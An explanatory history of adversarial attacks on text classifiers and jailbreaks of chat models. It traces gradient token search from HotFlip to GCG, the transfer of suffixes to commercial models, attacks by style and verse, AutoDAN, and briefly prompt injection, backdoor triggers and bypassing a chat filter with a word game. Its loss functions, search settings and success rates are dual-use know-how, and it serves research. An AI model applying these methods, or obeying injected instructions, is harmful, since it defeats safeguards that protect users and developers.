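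In these experiments, an attacker did not need to be subtle against one type of classifier with no spelling checker in front of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their study because people easily notice misspellings and software can reverse them.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also put more weight on natural wording than Chen and colleagues did, pointing out that a phishing email must fool its recipient as well as the filter. Chen and colleagues had in mind attackers who send abuse and want the recipient to recognise it.

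Others have since moved towards more realistic attackers. For example, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) simulates content moderation with realistic limits on the number of queries.

### Why a jailbreak has no original text to resemble

Carlini and colleagues define a successful attack on a chat model without mentioning an original text. An input *X* causes harm if

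isToxic(Gen(*X*)) = true

where Gen(*X*) is the model's reply and isToxic is a test for toxic content, in their case a search for words from a list. The definition contains no *y*(*x*), so there is no correct label for an altered prompt to change by accident, and the original reason for limiting changes disappears. As Rando and colleagues put it, the safety property is independent of the input: a forbidden reply is a failure whatever the prompt was. With no need for stealth either, Carlini and colleagues made no effort to keep their attacks meaningful.

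Chen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about stealth by a different argument. Their attacker had a message to deliver, so the altered text had to keep its malicious meaning. In a jailbreak, the harmful content is in the model's answer, and the prompt can be nonsense. The similarity is therefore not evidence that the jailbreak researchers took the idea from the earlier paper.

The attacker's original request still matters in one way, because the attacker wants an answer to it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave the request intact and add a string of freely chosen tokens after it. They search for a string that makes the model begin by agreeing and repeating the request. If they aimed only for a word of agreement, the added text might change the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and the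 model would agree to that without answering the original request.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, build this requirement into their definition:

𝒥(ℳ(*x*<sub>jailbreak</sub>), *x*<sub>malicious</sub>) = 1

Here ℳ is the chat model, *x*<sub>malicious</sub> is the original request and 𝒥 is a judge that returns 1 if the reply successfully answers that request. The prompt must keep the request's intent, but its wording can change completely.

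If attackers can use any prompt, they can get harmful output without revealing a meaningful new weakness. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. They see no clear universal standard for which prompts should count as valid or novel attacks.

### When concealment matters again

Carlini and colleagues distinguish the malicious user from a malicious third party, who targets a model that somebody else is using. For example, if an honest person has an assistant that reads and writes their email, an outsider could send a message that instructs the assistant to forward private emails. Carlini and colleagues say that stricter constraints might apply to this kind of attack, called prompt injection, but they did not test such constraints.

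Any such constraint would differ from the old one because the outsider writes the whole email, so it doesn't have to resemble an earlier version. It has to avoid alarming the person who might open it, but not if nobody reads the assistant's incoming mail. Rando and colleagues accordingly describe prompt injection as unbounded too, while noting that attackers can embed instructions in harmless-looking text. If people inspect the training data, someone who plants a backdoor has a similar reason to choose an unobtrusive trigger.

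Software can also detect an attack. Many automatically generated jailbreaks contain gibberish, so a developer can block prompts with unusually high perplexity. An attacker facing such a filter must again constrain the text, even if no human sees it.

Boreiko and colleagues proposed making such a limit the standard for comparing jailbreaks. Reported success rates were hard to compare because the attacks differed widely in fluency and in the computation they required. Image researchers had avoided this problem by agreeing on a maximum pixel change. Boreiko and colleagues say that agreement led to significant progress but also held back work on more realistic attacks.

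Their measure uses counts of neighbouring tokens in a collection of web pages, books, code and other text totalling about a trillion tokens. For a window of eight tokens, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>8</sub>, the perplexity is

PPL = ( ∏<sub>i=2</sub><sup>8</sup> 1 / *P*(*w*<sub>i</sub> | *w*<sub>i−1</sub>) )<sup>1/7</sup>

where *P*(*w*<sub>i</sub> | *w*<sub>i−1</sub>) is the estimated probability that one token follows the other. If each of the seven steps had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. Boreiko and colleagues set the maximum at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of natural text. They also capped the computing an attacker could use, at 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations.

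They chose token counts over a language model's own perplexity because the counts take little compute to look up, give the same result whichever chat model is attacked, and are harder for an attacker to exploit.

The researchers then adapted well-known attacks to stay under the limit. Success rates against recent models were lower than earlier papers had reported, but attacks that searched token by token still did better than attacks in which a language model wrote fluent prompts. In one example against Llama 2, staying under the limit increased the computation required sixtyfold.

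The resulting string had many ordinary words but made no sense as a sentence. The limit brings back only part of the old constraint, because a text can pass a statistical test for oddness and still look very odd to a person.

### Two datasets with the same name

The name of Chen and colleagues' collection, AdvBench, has caused a separate confusion. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the same name for a set of harmful requests and strings for testing chat models. The earlier collection contains labelled tweets, reviews, news articles and emails for testing classifiers. "AdvBench" is an obvious abbreviation of "adversarial benchmark", so the shared name is not evidence that one group borrowed from the other.

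Later references sometimes credit the wrong people. A library catalogue entry lists Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) as the creators of *AdvBench*, a dataset for testing jailbreak detection, but they only used it in their own research. The homepage given in the entry is called "llm-attacks", the name under which Zou and colleagues released their code.

A similar mix-up probably occurred in July 2026. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors that stop a model from refusing also work on harmful requests from other sources. They list AdvBench as a source of prompts, alongside several well-known sets of harmful requests, but cite Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper for it and cite Zou and colleagues only for their attack method. Chen and colleagues' collection was not built as a set of requests to a chat model, so Hughes and colleagues almost certainly meant Zou and colleagues'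 2023 dataset. Anyone counting citations to trace influence would record a link from classifier research to chat-model research, although the two datasets probably share only a name.

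## Using gradients to choose tokens

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack they tested on their benchmark, AdvBench. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string one token at a time, using the chat model's gradients to choose which tokens to try. This gradient-guided token search goes back to a 2017 attack on a news classifier. Each later paper in the sequence cites its predecessor beside the method it reuses, which is good evidence that the technique was inherited.

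### Estimating every swap at once

A black-box attack such as TextFooler tests each replacement by querying the classifier with the changed text. Testing every single-token replacement in a 20-token text, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, would take about 640,000 queries, and the attacker would have to repeat them after each change. With white-box access, an attacker can estimate all 640,000 effects from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient.

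Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate against a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. The mathematics is the same for words and tokens. A program can represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for each item in the vocabulary. The token's own slot contains 1 and all the others contain 0. Replacing token *a* with token *b* subtracts 1 from slot *a* and adds 1 to slot *b*. Let *x* be the original text, *d* this change and *J* the loss for the correct label. Close to *x*, the loss behaves roughly like a flat slope, so

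*J*(*x* + *d*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + ∇*J*(*x*) · *d*

Because *d* has only two entries that are not zero, the estimated change in the loss is

Δ*J* ≈ ∂*J*/∂*x*<sup>(b)</sup> − ∂*J*/∂*x*<sup>(a)</sup>

The gradient contains a derivative for every slot at every position, so a single gradient can be used to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss. To raise the loss, the attacker picks the swap with the largest estimated increase.

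Later papers express the same quantity in terms of embeddings, as Δ*J* ≈ (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>a</sub>) · *g*. Here *e*<sub>a</sub> and *e*<sub>b</sub> are the embeddings of the two tokens, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position.

An invented classifier that sorts short notes into "gardening" and "cooking" shows how well the estimate works. It gives "water the mint" a probability of 82% for "gardening", which is correct. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.2. The attacker may replace "mint" with one of four other plants. Each word has an embedding of just two numbers, (*r*, *s*), and the loss depends on them as follows:

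*J* = 0.2 + *r* + 2*s* − *s*²

"Mint" is at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 2). The estimated rise in the loss is therefore *r* + 2*s*.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated rise | Actual rise | New probability of "gardening" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fern | (−0.1, 0) | −0.10 | −0.10 | 90% |
| beans | (1.0, 0.3) | 1.60 | 1.51 | 18% |
| leeks | (0.1, 1.0) | 2.10 | 1.10 | 27% |
| basil | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2.50 | 0.25 | 64% |

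"Basil" has the highest estimate, but the classifier still labels "water the basil" correctly. The estimate leaves out the term −*s*², which is large for words far from "mint". If the attacker instead tests the three words with the highest estimates, "beans" is the best, and it changes the label to "cooking". The gradient is good enough to rule out "fern" but not to choose among the leading candidates. Most of HotFlip's successors therefore use the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then run the model on those tokens.

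Ebrahimi and colleagues relied on the estimates alone, but kept the ten most promising altered texts at each step. For more than 90% of news stories, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from world news to science and technology. The changes lowered people's accuracy at labelling the stories by less than two percentage points.

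The same method rarely worked for replacing words. The researchers required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common words. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. A gradient can rank the whole vocabulary, but these rules leave few words to choose from.

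### One string for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, gave the search more freedom. They left the original text alone and put a few new tokens in front of it, which didn't have to mean anything. They also wanted the same tokens to work on every input. Their search looks for a universal trigger *t*<sub>adv</sub> that minimises the average loss

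𝔼<sub>t∼𝒯</sub> [ ℒ(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*<sub>adv</sub>; *t*)) ]

Here *t* is a text drawn from the dataset 𝒯, *f* is the model and *ỹ* is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The loss measures how far the model's output is from *ỹ*, so the attacker now tries to lower it.

The search starts with a neutral string, such as "the" repeated three times. The program puts the string in front of a batch of texts, averages the gradients over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements, for example 20 for each position. It then runs the model with these replacements, moving from left to right, and keeps the versions with the lowest actual loss. Wallace and colleagues found that testing several candidates greatly improved the results compared with simply taking the one with the best estimate.

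Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, adding one word lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.15% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. That word was also the one most strongly associated with the label "contradiction" in the dataset, so the trigger had exposed a shortcut the model had learned from its training data.

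The experiment closest to later jailbreaks used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. The researchers wrote 30 racist statements and searched for a six-token string that made such statements likely. The model then generated 100 texts, 63 of which contained an explicitly racist statement. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so this was not a jailbreak, but the researchers were already trying to produce a kind of text rather than a label. They could not specify the exact output in advance, so they settled for text similar to their 30 examples.

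### The same search without an attacker

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the search to find out what language models have learned. Models such as BERT fill in blanks, so a researcher can test one by adding a phrase like "this movie was ___" to a review and checking whether the model gives a higher probability to "fantastic" or "terrible". The result depends heavily on the phrase, and people are not good at guessing which will work best.

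AutoPrompt searches for the phrase automatically. At a given position, it shortlists the *k* tokens *w* that maximise

*e*<sub>w</sub> · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*<sub>prompt</sub>)

where *y* is the correct label and *x*<sub>prompt</sub> is the review with the added tokens. The current token's embedding doesn't appear because it is the same for every candidate and can't affect their order. The program runs the model on each of the *k* candidates and keeps the best. The mathematics is that of universal triggers, except that the chosen answer is now the right one. With a hand-written phrase, BERT classified 63.2% of film-review sentences correctly. With AutoPrompt's tokens, it classified 82.3% correctly, without any further training. The added words were as nonsensical as the attack triggers had been.

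Shin and colleagues describe AutoPrompt's search as a variant of the one in the 2019 universal-triggers paper, and the two papers share two authors. Later histories often leave out the 2019 paper. Zou and colleagues credit AutoPrompt with improving the search by running the model to test several candidates, although the 2019 attack had already done this.

### Moving between the words

Other researchers tried to make text behave more like an image, so that an attacker could adjust it by tiny amounts. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, did this with a table of probabilities. Their attack, GBDA, gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and feeds the model the corresponding weighted average of embeddings:

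*e*(π<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> (π<sub>i</sub>)<sub>j</sub> *e*(*j*)

where (π<sub>i</sub>)<sub>j</sub> is the probability of token *j* at position *i*. In the gardening example, a position that is 70% "mint" and 30% "leeks" has the embedding (0.03, 0.3), which belongs to no word. The probabilities can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. The attack adds random noise in a way that keeps most mixtures close to a single token, a technique called Gumbel-softmax. At the end it draws actual tokens from the probabilities until one of the resulting texts fools the model.

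GBDA was still an attack on classifiers with the usual constraints. Its loss had three parts:

ℒ = ℓ<sub>adv</sub> + λ<sub>lm</sub> · NLL + λ<sub>sim</sub> · ρ

The first part falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. NLL is high when a language model finds the text improbable, and ρ is high when the meaning differs from the original. The two λ values set how much fluency and meaning count. On a dataset of news stories, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

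Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, were not attacking anything. They wanted short prompts that would make an image generator reproduce the content or style of a given picture. Their method, PEZ, keeps a continuous point **P** for each position and repeatedly applies

**P** ← **P** − γ ∇ℒ(Proj(**P**))

Proj(**P**) is the nearest real token's embedding, and γ sets the size of the step. The program computes the gradient at the real token but uses it to update the continuous point **P**.

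In the gardening example, an attacker starts at "mint", at (0, 0), and takes steps of 0.2 times the gradient to raise the loss on the correct label. The first step leads to (0.2, 0.4), where the nearest word is still "mint". A method that moved back to the nearest word after every step would never leave "mint". PEZ keeps the unrounded point, so the second step leads to (0.4, 0.8), where the nearest word is "leeks". Wen and colleagues took this idea from research on training networks whose weights can have only a few values, where rounding also erased small steps.

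Both methods risk losing progress when they turn their continuous result into tokens. HotFlip and its direct descendants avoid that risk because they always work from a real text and change one token at a time.

### The old attacks meet a chat model

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two of these methods, GBDA and ARCA, on Vicuna, an open chat model based on Meta's LLaMA and trained to avoid harmful output. Jones and colleagues had published ARCA earlier that year as a way to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen text. ARCA descends from HotFlip. According to Zou and colleagues, it improves the estimate by measuring the gradient at several possible tokens for a position, instead of only at the current one.

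The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a harmless conversation, either before or after the user's question, and had to make the model produce a particular toxic word or short phrase.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

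ARCA's poor result on Vicuna in the bottom row may not mean that Vicuna's training had made it safe. In the row above, ARCA did even worse on LLaMA when the attack's tokens came before the question, although LLaMA's developers had not tried to train it against toxic output. Placing the tokens farther from the model's reply was enough to make the attack fail.

Carlini and colleagues reasoned that the attacks had failed either because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were too weak to show that it was not. To find out which, they needed problems that they knew were solvable.

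The researchers built these test cases with GPT-2. After the word "Barack", for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama", but if the earlier text has an opening bracket just before "Barack", the model may close the bracket instead. The researchers took many such passages from Wikipedia, tried up to a million beginnings for each one, and recorded rare continuations, with a probability of about one in a million. They then gave the attacks the same passage, the rare continuation as a target, and as many tokens to fill in as the beginning had. Every case had at least one answer, which the researchers had already found by brute force.

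ARCA solved 11.1% of these test cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

If an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure does not prove that no solution exists. GPT-2 was also an easier target than Vicuna, so the researchers saw no reason to expect the attack to do better on Vicuna. The test did not directly show whether Vicuna had any adversarial inputs, so the researchers turned to chat models that also accept pictures, including some built on Vicuna. They could attack these models with standard methods from image research, and the altered pictures produced the toxic output every time. A picture reaches the language model as a series of embeddings, so some embeddings clearly overcame the training. This did not establish whether any sequence of real tokens could do the same, but the researchers conjectured that a better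 text attack would succeed.

### What GCG changed

GCG was published a month after the June paper, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both. Zou and colleagues say that very similar versions of GCG's parts already existed and that their contribution was to combine them carefully.

They began with the target, a reply that opens by agreeing and repeating the request. If *x*<sub>1:n</sub> is the whole prompt and *x*\*<sub>n+1</sub>, …, *x*\*<sub>n+H</sub> are the *H* tokens of that opening, the loss is

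ℒ(*x*<sub>1:n</sub>) = − Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>H</sup> log *p*(*x*\*<sub>n+i</sub> | the prompt and the target tokens before it)

The loss falls as the agreeing opening becomes more probable. It covers only the first words of the reply because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The attacker therefore no longer has to specify the harmful text, which solves the problem Wallace and colleagues had met with GPT-2. The loss also measures the search's progress while the model is still refusing, since two prompts can produce the same refusal even when one makes the agreeing opening a thousand times more probable.

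The target did not come from research on text classifiers. Zou and colleagues trace it to people who wrote jailbreaks by hand and had noticed that asking for a reply beginning with "sure" helped. They also cite the June paper, which had used the first few tokens of a harmful reply as its target.

The search itself extends AutoPrompt. For each position *i* in the added string, the program shortlists the *k* tokens with the most promising gradients:

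𝒳<sub>i</sub> = Top-*k*( −∇<sub>e<sub>xi</sub></sub> ℒ(*x*<sub>1:n</sub>) )

The program then makes *B* altered strings, each by picking a random position and replacing its token with a random one from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all *B* strings and keeps the one with the lowest loss for the next step. In the main experiments, the string had 20 tokens, *k* was 256, *B* was 512 and the program ran for 500 steps, so each step tested 512 of 5,120 shortlisted swaps.

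AutoPrompt, given the same number of swaps to test in each step, tests them all at one position chosen in advance. If only three of the 20 positions have a swap that would help, AutoPrompt has a 15% chance of choosing one of them, and otherwise the step achieves nothing. GCG tests about 26 swaps at every position, so it could find a helpful one at any of the three. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it mattered.

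Finally, they searched for one string that would work on many requests. The program sums the gradients from several requests to make the shortlists, and sums the losses to choose the winner. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current string works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using them all from the start. The sums can also include several models, as long as they divide text into the same tokens.

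Summing over inputs is the same idea as the average loss in the universal-triggers paper. Wallace and colleagues also combined models, averaging the gradients of two classifiers to attack a third. The evidence for inheritance is weaker here than for the search, because Zou and colleagues cite the 2019 paper in their review of earlier work, as an example of universal attacks and of transfer, but not where they describe their own method for combining requests and models.

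### How much the new search mattered

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on the same models, using two tasks. In the harder task, the attack had to make the model print a given harmful string exactly. In the other, the attack used 25 harmful requests to build a single suffix, a string placed after the request. That suffix then had to get the model to answer any of 100 new harmful requests.

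| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | New requests, Vicuna-7B | New requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

On the exact strings, GCG's new search raised the success rate on Vicuna from 25% to 88%, while the two methods that move between words never succeeded. GCG also did far better than the other methods on new requests to Llama 2, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse.

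On Vicuna, however, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on new requests. In this comparison, AutoPrompt used GCG's target and its way of combining requests, so the two methods differed only in how they searched. A search method designed in 2020 to find out what BERT knew could therefore jailbreak a 2023 chat model once it had a suitable target.

This also helps to explain how attacks of the same family could score 6 to 8% on Vicuna in June and 98% in July. The June attacks had to make the model swear in the middle of an innocent conversation. In July the harmful request was already in the prompt, and any reasonable attempt to fulfill it counted as a success. Only the July paper's exact-string task resembles the one from June.

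Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had done this before because researchers were still thinking in terms of classifiers, where causing an error with meaningless text is unimpressive and most of the effort goes into keeping the original meaning. HotFlip's results fit that explanation, since it found only 41 examples under a strict rule about meaning, and later methods based on it did much better without one. But the universal triggers of 2019 were already meaningless strings, so at least some researchers had dropped the rule years before GCG. A shortage of targets probably mattered as well. Gradient search needs a model's weights, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's. Vicuna came out in March 2023, only four months before GCG.

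### Many requests, many models

GCG's suffixes became known as both universal, meaning that one string works on many requests, and transferable, meaning that a string works on models the attacker did not use to build it. A suffix can have either property without the other. For example, it might defeat every refusal by Vicuna but have no effect on other models, or a string built for a single request might get every model to answer that request.

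The 98% and 84% in the table above are the evidence for universality, because they measure success on requests that the search had never used. The evidence for transfer comes from a separate experiment with 388 requests and five commercial models. The program built two suffixes using Vicuna models and a third using both Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models. A fourth suffix joined these three end to end.

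| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In their introduction, Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and of 2.1% against Claude. The high figure applies to GPT-3.5, and the paper elsewhere gives it as 86.6% or 87.9%. It counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked. That is a fair measure of the danger, because a real attacker can try all four, but no single suffix reached that rate on a commercial model. On GPT-3.5, the best of the three short suffixes got answers to 47.4% of the requests, and the fourth, which joined them, to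 79.6%. On several open models that the search had not used, a single suffix worked almost every time. The low figure applies only to Claude 2, and the same attack succeeded on 47.9% of requests to Claude 1.

Zou and colleagues suggest that their attacks had high success rates on GPT-3.5 probably because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer well from a copy of a model to the original. Claude 2's low rate may be partly due to a separate filter, which seemed to block some requests in the chat interface before they reached the model. In one example, Zou and colleagues got past the filter by first playing a word game that replaced the key terms.

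The suffix's success rate on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models used to build it was still dropping slightly. The suffix was adapting to peculiarities of those models. Wallace and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019 with a system that answers questions about a passage. Removing tokens from a trigger always made it less effective on the model they had built it for, but shortening one trigger raised its success rate on another model from 49.7% to 72.9%.

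More recent tests confirm that plain GCG suffixes can transfer, but how well depends greatly on the target. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, built suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat alone, using 20 harmful requests, and tried them on 200 others. These are their results for GCG before they added their own improvements:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (used to build the suffix) | 43.7% |
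| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-It | 5.8% |

The suffixes worked better on four other open models than on the one used to build them. This may be partly because those models would have answered some of the requests anyway; Xiao and colleagues' comparison does not include results for requests without a suffix. Gemma is a small open model, but its result is as low as some of the 2023 results for Claude, so a model does not have to be a large commercial system to resist transferred attacks. Neither commercial model in the test is close to the strongest available in 2026.

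GCG can also fail when it has direct access to the model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on three open models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. With GPT-4o judging the answers, it succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% to one with 1 billion and 4.0% to one with 20 billion. They conclude that larger models are more robust because the loss changes in more complicated ways and the search has more trouble finding a low point.

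Their experiment can't separate size from other causes. The models came from three different companies, and the largest was also the only one that reasons at length before answering, which makes an agreeing opening a less natural target. The search was also small, testing 100 strings at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in all, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. GCG may have been too weak an attack here, the same problem that Carlini and colleagues identified with earlier attacks in 2023.

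### New attacks from old parts

By 2026, researchers had derived more than 30 methods from GCG, and AI agents had begun to write new ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents repeatedly designed a search algorithm, tested it and used the results to design the next. The agents made most of their progress by recombining parts of published methods and tuning their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had become stuck.

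To see how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers gave some of them the code and results of 33 published methods and others only GCG. The task was to make a model produce random sequences of tokens. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with all 33 methods but no lower than 2.12 with GCG alone, even though it found one of the missing methods online.

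The main component of the winning combination was a 2024 method that, like GBDA and unlike HotFlip, starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually forces each position towards a single token. GBDA had failed on every exact string in 2023, but other researchers had continued to use mixtures of tokens, and the agent found their work in the library.

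## Rewriting a request in ordinary language

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, but jailbreaks written by hand are usually fluent. Some change only the form of a request, for example by turning it into verse. Researchers had been attacking classifiers with such changes of form since at least 2018. Other fluent jailbreaks add instructions, such as to answer in character, and exploit the fact that the model is trained to do what users ask.

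A sentiment classifier isn't trained to follow instructions. If a hostile restaurant review ends with a request to treat it as praise, a chat model may follow the request, but the classifier only uses those words as a little more evidence of the review's sentiment.

### The same meaning in different grammar

Word-substitution attacks change a sentence's words but keep its structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues changed the structure instead, training a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form, such as a question or a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause.

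Training the network required many pairs of sentences that share a meaning but differ in grammar. The researchers used more than 50 million, produced by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection and pairing each result with the original English. A parser then labelled the structure of every sentence. To attack a classifier, their program rewrote each text using ten randomly chosen structures, discarded paraphrases that differed too much from the original, and checked whether any of the rest made the classifier change a correct answer. It didn't use the classifier's scores to guide the rewriting.

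In one case, a classifier correctly judged the sentiment of "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but got it wrong when the sentence was reworded as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

At least one paraphrase fooled the classifier for 41.8% of film-review sentences and 33.8% of examples in SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Translating sentences into Czech and back, which mostly changed individual words, fooled the classifiers about 20% of the time on both datasets. Crowd workers gave the original label to 77% of a sample of the successful film-review paraphrases, so most of these were real classifier errors.

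Iyyer and colleagues then added paraphrases to the training data. The attack's success rate on film-review sentences fell to 31.4%, and accuracy on ordinary sentences hardly changed. The classifier had apparently failed partly because its training data contained too few ways of saying the same thing. However, the test used the same set of sentence structures as the added training data, so it doesn't show that the classifier could handle unfamiliar ones.

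### The same meaning in a different style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers by changing a text's style rather than its grammar. Three of the researchers had also worked on the particle swarm attack. Their program used a paraphrasing system built on GPT-2 to rewrite each text in the styles of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics. It could submit up to 50 versions to the classifier and needed to see only the label. If several versions fooled the classifier, the program kept the one closest in meaning to the original. The researchers also used style as a backdoor trigger.

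They compared their attack with the 2018 one. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Task | Grammar attack (2018) | Style attack (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| Hate speech detection | 6.6% | 51.3% |
| Topic of news stories | 33.0% | 58.4% |

Qi and colleagues suspected that both attacks did worse on hate speech because the classifier relied on particular abusive words, which are hard to remove by paraphrasing.

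The 91.5% overstates the classifier's weakness. Annotators read 200 of the successful film-review examples and found that only 49.5% still had the original sentiment. The figure for the grammar attack was 43%, far below the 77% that Iyyer and colleagues had reported. The two studies asked annotators different questions, and making 50 attempts against a stronger classifier also gives a program more chances to produce a paraphrase that has changed the sentiment.

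This second attack builds on the grammar attack, which Qi and colleagues name as the most similar earlier work and use as a baseline. Research of this kind continued after chat models appeared. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) lists several attacks that change a text's style, including one that does so to give an optimization program more candidates to search.

### Harmful requests in verse

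Researchers again used poetry to attack chat models in November 2025. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each disguising a harmful request in metaphor and ending with an instruction. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine companies. On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20, and GPT-5 nano to none.

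The 62% has no matching figure for the same requests in prose. To compare prose with verse in a larger experiment, the researchers had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse.

| Company | Unsafe replies to prose | Unsafe replies to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
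| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All nine companies | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The attack is less universal than the paper's title suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies to verse 0.6% of the time and to prose 2.3% of the time. The rate of unsafe replies varies much more between companies than between verse and prose on the most resistant models.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from style, because the poems contain metaphor and narrative as well as rhythm, and Bisconti and colleagues did not test these separately. Metaphor can replace the words that reveal what a request is for, which may be how verse avoids the problem that Qi and colleagues had with hate speech. The researchers checked that each converted request stayed in the same category of harm, which is a weaker test than checking that it still asks for the same thing. Half the restyled reviews in the 2021 study no longer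 had their original sentiment, so some change in meaning seems likely here too.

Larger models were sometimes more vulnerable. In the 1,200-request test, the unsafe rate for verse was 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for the full GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to understand a request expressed through metaphor. Google's three models, though, all had rates between 64% and 67%.

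The paper by Bisconti and colleagues cites neither the 2018 grammar attack nor the 2021 style attack. It calls poetic style "a relatively unexplored domain in adversarial research", although romantic poetry was one of the five styles Qi and colleagues used in the 2021 attack. Deutsche Welle's *Are poets the new hackers?* reports that the result surprised the researchers. This evidence suggests that they rediscovered the idea, but it is not conclusive, because they cite 2024 research on stylistic jailbreaks and the older idea could have reached them through it.

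### Breeding whole prompts

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied genetic search to jailbreaks. Alzantot and colleagues had used genetic search to alter film reviews by replacing one word at a time. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts, starting from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt that ChatGPT users had shared online. It combines both kinds of fluent jailbreak, because it varies the wording of a prompt that already exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions.

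AutoDAN ranks its candidates by GCG's loss, the improbability of a reply that begins by agreeing. It needs the model's probabilities for this but not its gradients. Liu and colleagues added the parts of the method one by one and measured success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting any reply without a stock phrase of refusal:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt, unchanged | 2.3% |
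| Genetic search from a plain instruction | 27.3% |
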